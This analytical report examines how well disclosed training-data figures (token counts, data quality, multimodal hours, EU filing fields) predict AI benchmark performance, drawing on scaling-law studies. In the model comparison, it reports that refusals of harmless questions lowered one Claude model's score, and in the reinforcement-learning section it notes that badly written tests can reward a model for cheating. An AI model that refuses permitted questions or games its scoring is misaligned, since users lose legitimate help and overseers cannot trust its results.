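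Li and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models. Their seven-billion-parameter model matched Llama 2 7B on CORE after training on 280 billion tokens, a seventh of Llama 2's total, and scored five points higher on MMLU. A run on 2.6 trillion tokens came within three points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute. That run used about 10,000 times the largest compute budget in Patel and Han's experiment. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, since Meta used its own training recipe, but they suggest that large gains from curation persist well beyond 10¹⁹ FLOP.

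Other research also points to data as a source of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a combined gain of less than tenfold from most of the model improvements it tested, and Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

### Does filtering still help with enough compute?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter training data at all. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, often for many passes, and compared their loss on three cleaner collections of text. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model did better with most of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better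 with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version. Larger models even learned something from extra pages whose words had been shuffled.

This is partly because the filtered sets ran out of new text. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, which the models had to repeat many times, while the unfiltered sample still had text the models hadn't seen. With the full archive, a developer would need far more compute before running out of good pages.

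Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute a model needs before unfiltered text beats filtered text. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens before unfiltered text beat text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, and about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Extending the trend to 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered Common Crawl would win at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolated this from samples 24,000 times smaller than the archive.

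Filtering should therefore still help today's developers, but the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. If one company reports 15 trillion tokens and another 40 trillion, the second may have filtered carelessly, or it may have had so much compute that mediocre pages were worth keeping. An outsider could not tell which without knowing how much compute the companies used.

The best dataset can also change with model size. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that results from 412-million-parameter models correlated well with those from seven-billion-parameter models (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the *Jais 2* team trained models of four sizes on three web datasets, and one dataset gave the best English scores only at the three smaller sizes. At the largest size, 1.3 billion parameters, another dataset scored higher, by 43.8% to 43.5%, though that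 difference is small enough to be chance.

Quality also depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares three 3.36-billion-parameter models, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different dataset. On all eight benchmarks tested, the more closely a dataset's word frequencies matched the benchmark's, the higher its model ranked. FineWeb-Edu did best on science questions, and Li and colleagues' dataset did best on questions about social situations. The third dataset has a lower reputation but beat both on two benchmarks, so a single quality score for each dataset would not have predicted these results.

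### What goes wrong in a regression on token counts

A forecaster might collect the token counts and benchmark scores of many past models, fit a line and use its slope to estimate what extra tokens are worth. To see the problem, suppose that models of the same size follow this rule:

C = a + b·log₂D + c·Q + s·S + error

Here C is capability, D is the number of tokens, Q is data quality and S is the developer's skill at everything else. Each doubling of the tokens adds b points. Outsiders can't observe Q or S, so they fit C to log₂D alone. With many models, and if the error is unrelated to D, the slope they find approaches

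b + c·q + s·k

where q is the average change in quality that goes with each doubling of tokens in the sample, and k is the same for skill. Statisticians call the extra terms omitted-variable bias. They disappear only if quality and skill are unrelated to the number of tokens, or if their effects happen to cancel.

Data quality and engineering skill tend to rise with dataset size. Filtering has improved as datasets have grown, and companies that can afford large datasets can also hire the best engineers. A line fitted to capability against token count therefore overstates the value of extra tokens. Stricter filtering has the opposite effect, because it raises quality by removing text. If that effect dominates, the line understates the value of tokens or even slopes downwards.

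In an invented example, each doubling of tokens adds 2 points, each unit of quality adds 5, and everyone is equally skilled. A model with 5 trillion tokens and zero quality scores 50.

| Tokens | Quality if smaller sets are better filtered | Score | Quality if it grows with the dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 3 | 65 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 trillion | 2 | 62 | 1 | 57 |
| 20 trillion | 1 | 59 | 2 | 64 |
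| 40 trillion | 0 | 56 | 3 | 71 |

When the smaller datasets are better filtered, the best model is trained on an eighth as many tokens as the worst, and the fitted line falls 3 points with each doubling of tokens. When quality grows with dataset size, the line rises 7 points per doubling. The true effect of doubling the tokens is a gain of 2 points in both cases.

A line with the wrong slope can still give good forecasts as long as quality keeps rising with quantity as it did before. In the second case, the line would correctly predict a score of 78 for a model with 80 trillion tokens if quality rose by another unit. If the developer only added more text of the same quality, the model would score 73. If the developer instead used a better filter that cut its 40 trillion tokens to 20 trillion and raised quality by one unit, the line would predict a drop from 71 to 64, but the score would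 rise to 74.

Including the release date in the regression controls only for the part of data quality that improves steadily over time. If every developer's dataset grows each year as its filters improve, the regression can't separate the effect of token count from that of release date. Comparing models from the same developer removes lasting differences in skill between developers, but not the effect of filter changes between models.

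The problem also shows up in real scores. Li and colleagues list seven models from other developers with seven or eight billion parameters and known token counts:

| Model | Tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1 trillion | 27.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2.1 trillion | 54.0% |
| MAP-Neo 7B | 4.5 trillion | 57.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 64.3% |
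| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 66.2% |

A line through these seven models' scores rises by about 9 points for each doubling of the tokens, or about 6 without Falcon. Li and colleagues' own models improved more slowly, from 50.8% with 280 billion tokens to 63.7% with 2.6 trillion, or 4 points per doubling. Part of that gain came from extra code and mathematics and from better text at the end of training. The line through all seven would have predicted about 49% for their 2.6-trillion-token model, almost 15 points too low. MAP-Neo had 1.7 times as many tokens as that model but scored nearly 7 points lower.

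A developer's skill and the quality of its data are hard to tell apart, even when the developer publishes a lot of detail. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, matched the scores of two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, though the newer families used about ten times as much compute. DeepMind's training data included about 2.1 terabytes of books, while the dataset used for the other two families included about 0.1 terabytes. But DeepMind's engineers may also have tuned their models better, and the scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

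### Can a public field stand in for quality?

A field in the EU filings could reduce this bias if it varied with data quality among otherwise similar models. The descriptions of the text don't help, because OpenAI uses the same phrase, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Its descriptions of its private datasets are also identical in the filings for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, apart from the model's name. Filtering for safety can also remove hazardous material, which lowers the count for reasons unrelated to general quality.

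Licensed data could improve a model, since publishers and archives can supply edited text that is not on the open web. But knowing whether developers report using it would not help to rank those at the frontier, because their answers hardly vary. Across a wider group, reported licensing would seem to predict capability, since the open models Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 report none in Maynard's comparison, while large companies generally report some. However, large companies also have far more compute and staff, so a regression would attribute the effect of their budgets to licensing.

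The data cut-off, the latest date on which the provider collected training data, does differ between models. It was August 2025 for GPT-5.2 and 6 August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. A later cut-off might suggest higher quality, since newer datasets have tended to be better, but it also follows the release date closely, and the release date is already a strong predictor. Extending the frontier's trend of 15 ECI points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, so adding the cut-off could not have improved this forecast.

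A cut-off date is weak evidence about most of the data, because a small late addition can move it by months. The AI Accountability Lab criticises providers for vaguely stating that they collected "some data" up to a given date. Recent web pages may be worse on average, since more of them contain text written by AI.

The names of public datasets could be more useful. If a developer says it used FineWeb-Edu, a forecaster can look up how models trained on that dataset compare with others. OpenAI names only Common Crawl, which could mean anything from all 240 trillion raw tokens to the best 1% of them. According to the AI Accountability Lab, most providers who name Common Crawl don't say which version they used.

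The AI Accountability Lab's grades for the filings don't help either, because small open models such as Baguettotron get better grades than GPT-6 Astra.

Figures for the share of each kind of text would be better than any of these fields. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected the size, token count, architecture and data mixture of 92 open models and tried to predict their benchmark scores. Using all four, rather than size and token count alone, cut the average error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. The error fell from 4.0 percentage points to 3.5 on MMLU, and from 8.1 to 6.9 on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The share of code was one of the most useful predictors. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code did better at programming and worse on several language tests.

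These gains are modest and come from dense models released by 2024, with at most 110 billion parameters. The study also compares existing models, so the share of code could partly stand in for other things a model's developers did well. To check, Liu and colleagues trained small models on different data mixtures and mostly found the same pattern.

Since many developers don't publish their mixtures, Liu and colleagues also estimated them from the models' output. They had each model write thousands of passages without a prompt and sorted the passages into categories such as web text, code and books. For models with known mixtures, the share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share of web text. The method requires a model that has only been pretrained, which developers of closed frontier models rarely release.

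## What image, audio and video quantities add

Three of the four size fields in an EU summary are for images, audio and video. Frontier developers mostly tick the largest band in these too, but the bands are measured in images and hours, which a forecaster can't put into a scaling law. The forecaster first has to work out how many tokens they represent, and then whether those tokens make a model any better.

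### How pictures and sound become tokens

The simplest way to feed an image to a language model is to cut it into square patches and turn each patch into a token. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels and used patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers computed from the pixels. Other developers train a separate program to convert an image into a series of codes from a fixed vocabulary, like the one used for text.

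Sound works in much the same way. The audio tokenizer in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) represents each second of sound as 40 tokens, each one of about 4,000 possible codes. Developers usually sample frames from a video and treat each one as an image. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni takes two frames a second and merges each pair into one, according to *EchoingPixels* (2025). In that set-up, a second of video becomes at most 144 visual tokens and 25 audio tokens.

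### The largest bands in tokens

AI companies publish the rates at which they convert images, audio and video to tokens because customers pay by the token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 258 tokens for an image of up to 384 pixels a side, 32 for a second of audio and 263 for a second of video. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 × 28 pixels, with a limit of 1,568 or 4,784 tokens per image, depending on the model.

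The table applies these rates to one billion images and one million hours (3.6 billion seconds) of audio or video, the lower limits of the largest EU bands.

| Data | Conversion rate | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 64 each (Anthropic, 224 × 224 pixels) | 0.06 trillion |
| Images | 258 each (Google, small image) | 0.26 trillion |
| Images | 1,229 each (OpenAI, 1024 × 1024 pixels) | 1.2 trillion |
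| Images | 4,784 each (Anthropic, upper limit) | 4.8 trillion |
| Audio | 25 a second (Qwen2.5-Omni) | 0.09 trillion |
| Audio | 40 a second (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 0.14 trillion |
| Video | 169 a second (Qwen2.5-Omni, with sound) | 0.61 trillion |
| Video | 263 a second (Google) | 0.95 trillion |

The lower limits for images, audio and video total between 0.8 and 6 trillion tokens, compared with 10 trillion for text. The true totals could be far larger, because none of these bands has an upper limit. Meta reports over 10 trillion tokens of audio for Muse Spark, which would be at least 70 million hours at 25 to 40 tokens a second.

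The conversion also depends heavily on resolution and frame rate. Google's figure of 263 tokens for a second of video is close to its figure for one small image, which suggests that it samples about one frame a second. The next table shows how the token total for a million hours of video, excluding sound, would change at other settings.

| Tokens per frame | One frame every 10 seconds | One frame a second | 24 frames a second |
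|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.05 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 258 | 0.09 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 22 trillion |
| 1,229 | 0.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 106 trillion |

The largest figure is about 2,000 times the smallest for the same footage. Developers can also train with different settings from the ones they charge customers for, and the EU form has no question about either.

Image, audio and video quantities affect estimates of training compute, because a visual token takes about as much computation as a text token. If a model trained on 10 trillion text tokens and 6 trillion others, a forecaster who put only the text tokens into 6ND would get a figure more than a third too low. A mixed total, such as the roughly 15 trillion text and visual tokens that Maynard reports for Kimi K2.5, is better for estimating compute than a text count. Some models also have a separate vision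 encoder, which processes images before the language model receives them and needs its own compute.

### Hours the model may never have heard

OpenAI reports over a million hours each of audio and video for GPT-6 Astra, but says it represented the audio partly through transcripts and the video partly through "transcripts, captions, or metadata". The hours may therefore measure the length of the original recordings, even where OpenAI trained the model only on text versions.

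Transcribing recordings produces far fewer tokens than encoding their audio or video frames. At 150 spoken words a minute, a million hours of speech contains 9 billion words, or about 12 billion text tokens. That is roughly a tenth of the audio tokens the same recordings would produce, and about 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens. At one frame a second, a million hours of video would produce roughly 40 to 80 times as many tokens from its frames as from its transcripts.

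Claude Opus 5 probably learned from transcripts too, since some of its synthetic data came from speech-to-text models, yet Anthropic marked audio and video "not applicable". The two companies may have treated some of their recordings the same way and reported them differently. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its reported hours GPT-6 Astra received as sound or video rather than transcripts, so the difference between the two models' training could be much smaller than it looks from the filings.

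### When kinds of data help each other

Researchers have extended scaling laws to mixtures of text, images and sound. An early study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), reports over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data and adds a term to the usual law for how each pair interacts. At small scale, the two kinds of data in a pair compete because they share the same parameters. This competition shrinks as the model and dataset grow, and the benefit of learning both together can eventually outweigh it. The law correctly predicted that speech and text would stop competing in a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens.

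Shukor and colleagues later trained 457 models on mixtures of images and text. The Chinchilla formula still worked when D was the total number of image and text tokens. The exponents were 0.30 for model size and 0.34 for data, close to the text-only values of 0.34 and 0.28.

Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a separate loss for each modality, using 268 runs on up to 150 billion tokens. For text trained alongside images, with no repeats, their law becomes

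L = E + A/(N·e^(−0.46s))^0.34 + B/(D·e^(−0.56s))^0.34

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of text tokens and s is the share of all training tokens that come from images. Suppose a developer adds 5 trillion image tokens to 10 trillion text tokens, so that s is one-third. The text loss is then what the model would have reached with 14% fewer parameters and 17% less text. This sounds serious, but it raises the size and data terms by only 5% and 7%. The Chinchilla law puts those terms at 0.104 and 0.084 nats for DeepSeek-V3, so the same mixture would add about 0.01 nats to the loss of a model like that.

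Sharing a model with other types of data hurts audio much more than images. If audio makes up a tenth of the training tokens, the model learns it as if it had only 19% of its parameters, compared with 47% for images at the same share. These coefficients come from small models and particular tokenizers, and Khandelwal and colleagues warn against treating them as universal. But in three larger or differently trained runs, the law predicted eight of nine losses within 2.6%.

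Other experiments suggest that images themselves are not the main reason multimodal training can hurt text performance. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion text tokens, with or without another 520 billion multimodal tokens. Adding plain video slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. They suspect the captions were responsible because they read differently from most web text. Their models also had separate parts for processing text and images, which reduces competition between the two.

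In the other direction, text seems to help models understand images. Khandelwal and colleagues analysed understanding and generation separately, and found that text helped models describe images but made them worse at generating images. Tong and colleagues found that text improved generation too, so the harm may depend on how a model represents images. That harm matters less for GPT-6 Astra, which only outputs text.

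The scaling laws give different estimates of how much visual data a large model needs. With 1,000 times more compute, the best number of visual tokens rises about 78-fold according to Tong and colleagues and 32-fold according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Shukor and colleagues' exponent gives a 26-fold rise in all tokens together. The estimates probably differ partly because Tong and colleagues measured how well models generate images, while Shukor and colleagues' models only wrote text.

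Repeated images also appear to lose value faster than repeated text. In Khandelwal and colleagues' fit, training on a set of images four times has about the same effect as training once on 1.95 times as many different images. For text, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 3.7 times. The difference may be partly because Khandelwal and colleagues used sparse models, which also overfit more than dense models on repeated text.

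### Does more data in a modality mean more skill in it?

A model needs some images to learn to interpret them, and within a single experiment its visual loss falls as it trains on more. A count of zero is useful for forecasting because a model trained on no audio almost certainly can't follow speech directly. Above zero, the count is a poor guide to how well a model handles images, audio or video.

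Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They trained others on 20 billion of those tokens plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All of the mixed models answered visual questions better, despite having a fifth as much of the most relevant data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, kept visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose on every group of visual tests, especially those that required knowledge or reading charts.

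The Meta study also found that models first trained on images late in pretraining tended to rely on what they had already learned from language.

Separate counts also don't show how many images come with matching text. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, tested whether such matching matters, using small networks that learned from pictures and recordings of digits. In one task, the networks had to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, which they couldn't work out from the picture or the recording alone. Extra unmatched pictures and recordings never helped, and the networks needed at least about 2,900 matched pairs before they began to learn the task. The experiment is tiny, but it suggests that a billion captioned photographs could teach a model things that a billion uncaptioned ones couldn't.

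Current models still make basic errors in visual perception despite training on very large image collections. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%.

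These percentages partly reflect the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 58% of the final set included an image. But on the first question of each group, the models averaged 98% in mathematics and 83% in vision, while people did better on visual questions than on mathematical ones.

More reasoning didn't fix the problem either, because thinking for longer is little help when a model has misread the picture. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistent answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

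*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar weakness on 522 harder visual tasks, where perception errors caused 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models. When five or more models failed the same task, usually about 80% of them failed for the same reason. This suggests a shared cause more than a shortage of images at one company. Captions may be part of the cause, because people who post a photograph of a bunch of keys rarely say how many there are.

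### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are a natural comparison because both filings report over a billion images, but only OpenAI's lists audio and video. Kelly and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 5, so the table uses the later Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, whose training data may differ. The questions are in groups of four similar ones, and the score is an estimate of how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row.

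| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols (mostly text) | 92.5% | 98.3% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| Spatial | 84.0% | 90.1% | 55.8% | 74.3% |
| Vision | 73.9% | 90.2% | 51.5% | 62.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scores 22 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 in vision, although the nearest filings for the two models show the same image band. If OpenAI's filing for GPT-6 Astra also covers GPT-6.2 Astra, those two models also have the same bands, despite vision scores of 73.9% and 90.2%.

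OpenAI's video might explain some of its lead in vision, since Tong and colleagues found that even unlabelled video helps a model answer questions about images. But GPT-6 Astra also leads on the mostly text-based questions, and its margin over Claude Fable 5.2 is similar there (9 points) to its margin in vision (12 points). A general advantage in reliability would produce a similar pattern. The test is also demanding, which magnifies small differences. On a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra averages 96.8%, Fable 5.2 93.4% and Opus 5.5 91.2%. Refusals to answer harmless questions lowered Opus 5.5's stricter score by another 4.4 points.

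Claude models have done better at coding than at vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes the earlier Claude Fable 5 as strong on coding and reasoning leaderboards, but the model solved only 3 of 85 visual puzzles. GPT-5.5, which has the largest bands for all four modalities, solved 9, while people averaged 96%. Ho and colleagues found the same split in older Claude models. A forecaster who lowered every capability estimate for Claude models because of missing audio and video would therefore have underestimated their coding ability.

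Controlled experiments give little reason to expect that training on more kinds of data improves models generally. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, gave models 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal ones. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same. The models trained with images got better at written puzzles about mazes and maps, and the gain grew with model size up to the largest tested, which used three billion parameters per token. So visual data can improve a particular text skill without noticeably changing the average score.

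Across the whole market, models with more modalities probably still score higher, partly because small models such as Phi-4 are often trained only on text. But, as with licensed data, a longer list of modalities is mostly a sign of a large budget.

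## From pretraining loss to benchmark scores, and what reinforcement learning changes

A forecaster with a good estimate of a model's pretraining loss still has to convert it into a benchmark score, which also depends on post-training. Most research on this step leaves out post-training and tests only whether the scores of larger pretrained models can be predicted from smaller ones.

### Two ways to predict a score

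The two-step method forecasts a benchmark score by first predicting the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve that relates compute or loss to this probability. They then fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, that relates the probability to the share of questions the models get right. For a large model, they predict the probability with the first curve and convert it to a score with the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used this method for Llama 3.

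The direct method fits a single curve from compute to the score. Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, use

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. If a model scores 37% and α is 0.2, for example, ten times the compute should give 53% and a hundred times should give 67%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%.

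### How a smooth fall in loss becomes a jump in accuracy

Suppose a model has to write a 20-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If its average loss on those tokens is l, it gives each one a probability of about e^(−l), and the whole answer a probability of e^(−20l). The table uses made-up numbers and assumes that every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on the answer.

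| Compute | Loss on the answer | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The loss falls at a steady rate, but the benchmark score barely changes for the first three models and then rises rapidly. Someone who tracked the loss on the answers, rather than only the benchmark score, could have anticipated the rise, which is the main argument for the two-step method.

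The same arithmetic magnifies errors. If the forecaster expects a loss of 0.10 but the true value is 0.12, the forecast score is 14% and the actual score is 9%. Krajewski and colleagues' main objection to the two-step method is that a mistake in the first curve carries over into the second. It is also unclear what to use as the middle step when a benchmark has many acceptable answers, as in programming, where a correct solution may look nothing like the reference solution.

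Some jumps have causes other than the scoring rule. Krajewski and colleagues cite one study that attributes apparent jumps to the scoring rule and another that links some of them to real changes once a model's loss falls below a certain level. Jumps of the second kind would remain even if the scoring rule gave partial credit.

### Multiple choice and other tests that resist prediction

Multiple-choice tests look easier to forecast, since the model only has to pick a letter. But it picks the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its score depends on the wrong options too. Consider three models of increasing size answering one question, again with made-up numbers:

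| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the most tempting wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 35% | wrong |
| Medium | 38% | 32% | right |
| Large | 44% | 47% | wrong |

As models get larger, the right option on a multiple-choice question can gain probability at every step, yet the largest model can still answer wrong because it gives another option more probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They traced the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to its accuracy and found that the scores became less closely related to compute along the way. To predict accuracy well, a forecaster would need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong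 answers change with scale, which can't be determined from pretraining loss.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 39% of them. On other tasks, scores jumped, followed no clear trend or even got worse. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

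### Direct laws on 130 training runs

Krajewski and colleagues got much better results. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and coding. They fitted the direct law to models that had used up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of larger ones. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

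These runs all had 20 tokens per parameter. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla law:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They left out the constant E because they assumed that an unlimited model could answer everything correctly. They tested this version on runs that used more compute than any in the fit, or 160 tokens per parameter, and its predictions were off by 1.8 points on average. So token and parameter counts together can predict benchmark scores quite accurately if everything else stays the same.

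That condition explains much of the disagreement with Lourie, Hu and Cho. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and well-established benchmarks, and when fitting the direct law they excluded scores less than five points above guessing as too noisy. The 46 tasks in Lourie, Hu and Cho probably include many on which small models do little better than guess. Krajewski and colleagues also forecast results only for models with at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest one used in the fit. DeepSeek-V3 used about 80 times more compute than the largest model in those forecasts.

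### The Pythia backtest

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a token count improves a forecast. It uses the Pythia models because their developers published many sizes, along with copies saved at known points during training. The eight models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The saved copies span about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute.

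The researchers gave each copy 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They recorded the pass rate for k attempts, meaning the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, with k as high as 10,000. Then they compared two formulas for the pass rate Q:

−log Q = E + A/C^α

−log Q = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ

The first formula uses only compute, and the second splits compute into parameters and tokens. The researchers fitted each formula to models below a compute limit and used it to predict the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on all 300 billion tokens. They then raised the limit step by step to see when the forecasts became reliable.

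The compute formula had to be fitted to data that included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or within 1.5 for 10,000 attempts. The formula with parameters and tokens needed models within 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. It also fitted the smaller models more closely, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did not predict the largest one significantly better. Its slight advantage at small k disappeared as k grew.

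Even the reliable forecasts were fairly rough. The compute formula's error levelled off at about 10% of −log Q, with either one attempt or 100. For a model with a true pass rate of 2%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 1.4% or 3.0%.

The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to forecast from published token counts. The researchers knew the exact token and parameter counts, and every model had trained on the same data with the same methods, yet breaking compute down into tokens and parameters hardly helped. An outsider comparing frontier models has none of those advantages. For a target of 10²⁶ FLOP, the Pythia result suggests that a forecaster would need scores from models trained in the same way with at least 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. A lab can train such models itself, but an outsider usually has to rely on older models built by other methods.

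However, the choice of target may have made the token count look less useful than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the compute formula follows from the formula with separate parameter and token counts if a developer always divides compute between the two in the best way. Both penalties then shrink in proportion to C^(−βγ/(β+γ)), and compute alone is enough to predict the score. The split matters when a developer departs from the best ratio, which adds a penalty that they also derive. The target had 25 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Separate counts might improve the forecast more for a heavily overtrained model such as Llama 3 8B, which had 1,875, but the backtest doesn't cover that case.

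The fitted constants also show that it is risky to apply a formula to a different family of models. For a single attempt at a GSM8K problem, the compute formula has an E of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or 14%. In the formula with parameters and tokens, E is 3.87 and the limit is 2%. Yet Microsoft's small Phi-3 solved most of the new problems that Scale AI wrote to match GSM8K. The limits evidently reflect Pythia's data and training methods, or the difficulty of extrapolating from such weak models.

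Schaeffer and colleagues tried a third predictor, the probability that a model assigns to a correct, fully written solution. Its fitted constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. Overall, its forecasts were about as accurate as those from the other two predictors. But it requires the target model's probabilities, or a forecast of them, so it is little use to someone who knows only how much data a closed model was trained on.

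### Training on attempts instead of text

The models discussed so far have had little or no post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing bugs. The model writes the text it trains on, so the training corpus contains at most the tasks.

A corpus count would capture little of the data used in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer adds 100,000 problems of 200 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, to the corpus. The model goes through the problems ten times, making 16 attempts at each one per pass, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. It would then train on 160 billion tokens of its own output, 8,000 times as many as the problems contain. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, generating and training on these tokens would use about 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.4% of the compute used in pretraining.

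Adding the attempts to the count wouldn't solve the problem, because their value depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. The result of an attempt carries one bit of information if the model passes half the time, but an average of 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. If it always passes or always fails, the results can't show which approach works better. The quality of the scoring matters too, since a badly written test can reward a model for cheating. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with software to score them. The number of tokens in those tasks would be a poor measure of what a model learns from them.

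Models built on the same pretrained base, like DeepSeek's V3 and R1, show how much later training can change scores. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, one that answers directly and one trained to reason at length first. They score 139.0 and 144.8, respectively, in Epoch AI's data on the ECI frontier. The exact number of pretraining tokens would have given a forecaster no reason to expect a difference.

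### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest case at the frontier comes from OpenAI. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows those figures as 机器之心 reports them, alongside Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
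| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's scale and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. On either scale, the gap is more than a year's progress at the frontier.

GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher on Anthropic's scale. Using that rate as a rough guide, a forecaster who looked only at loss would have expected the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 to change the score by less than one point. The forecaster would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

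*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The loss figures can't separate this effect from those of other changes after pretraining. For example, o3 uses far more computation per answer than GPT-4o because it writes out a long chain of reasoning first. But reinforcement learning also trained it to use that reasoning well, so the effects of the training and the extra computation are hard to measure separately.

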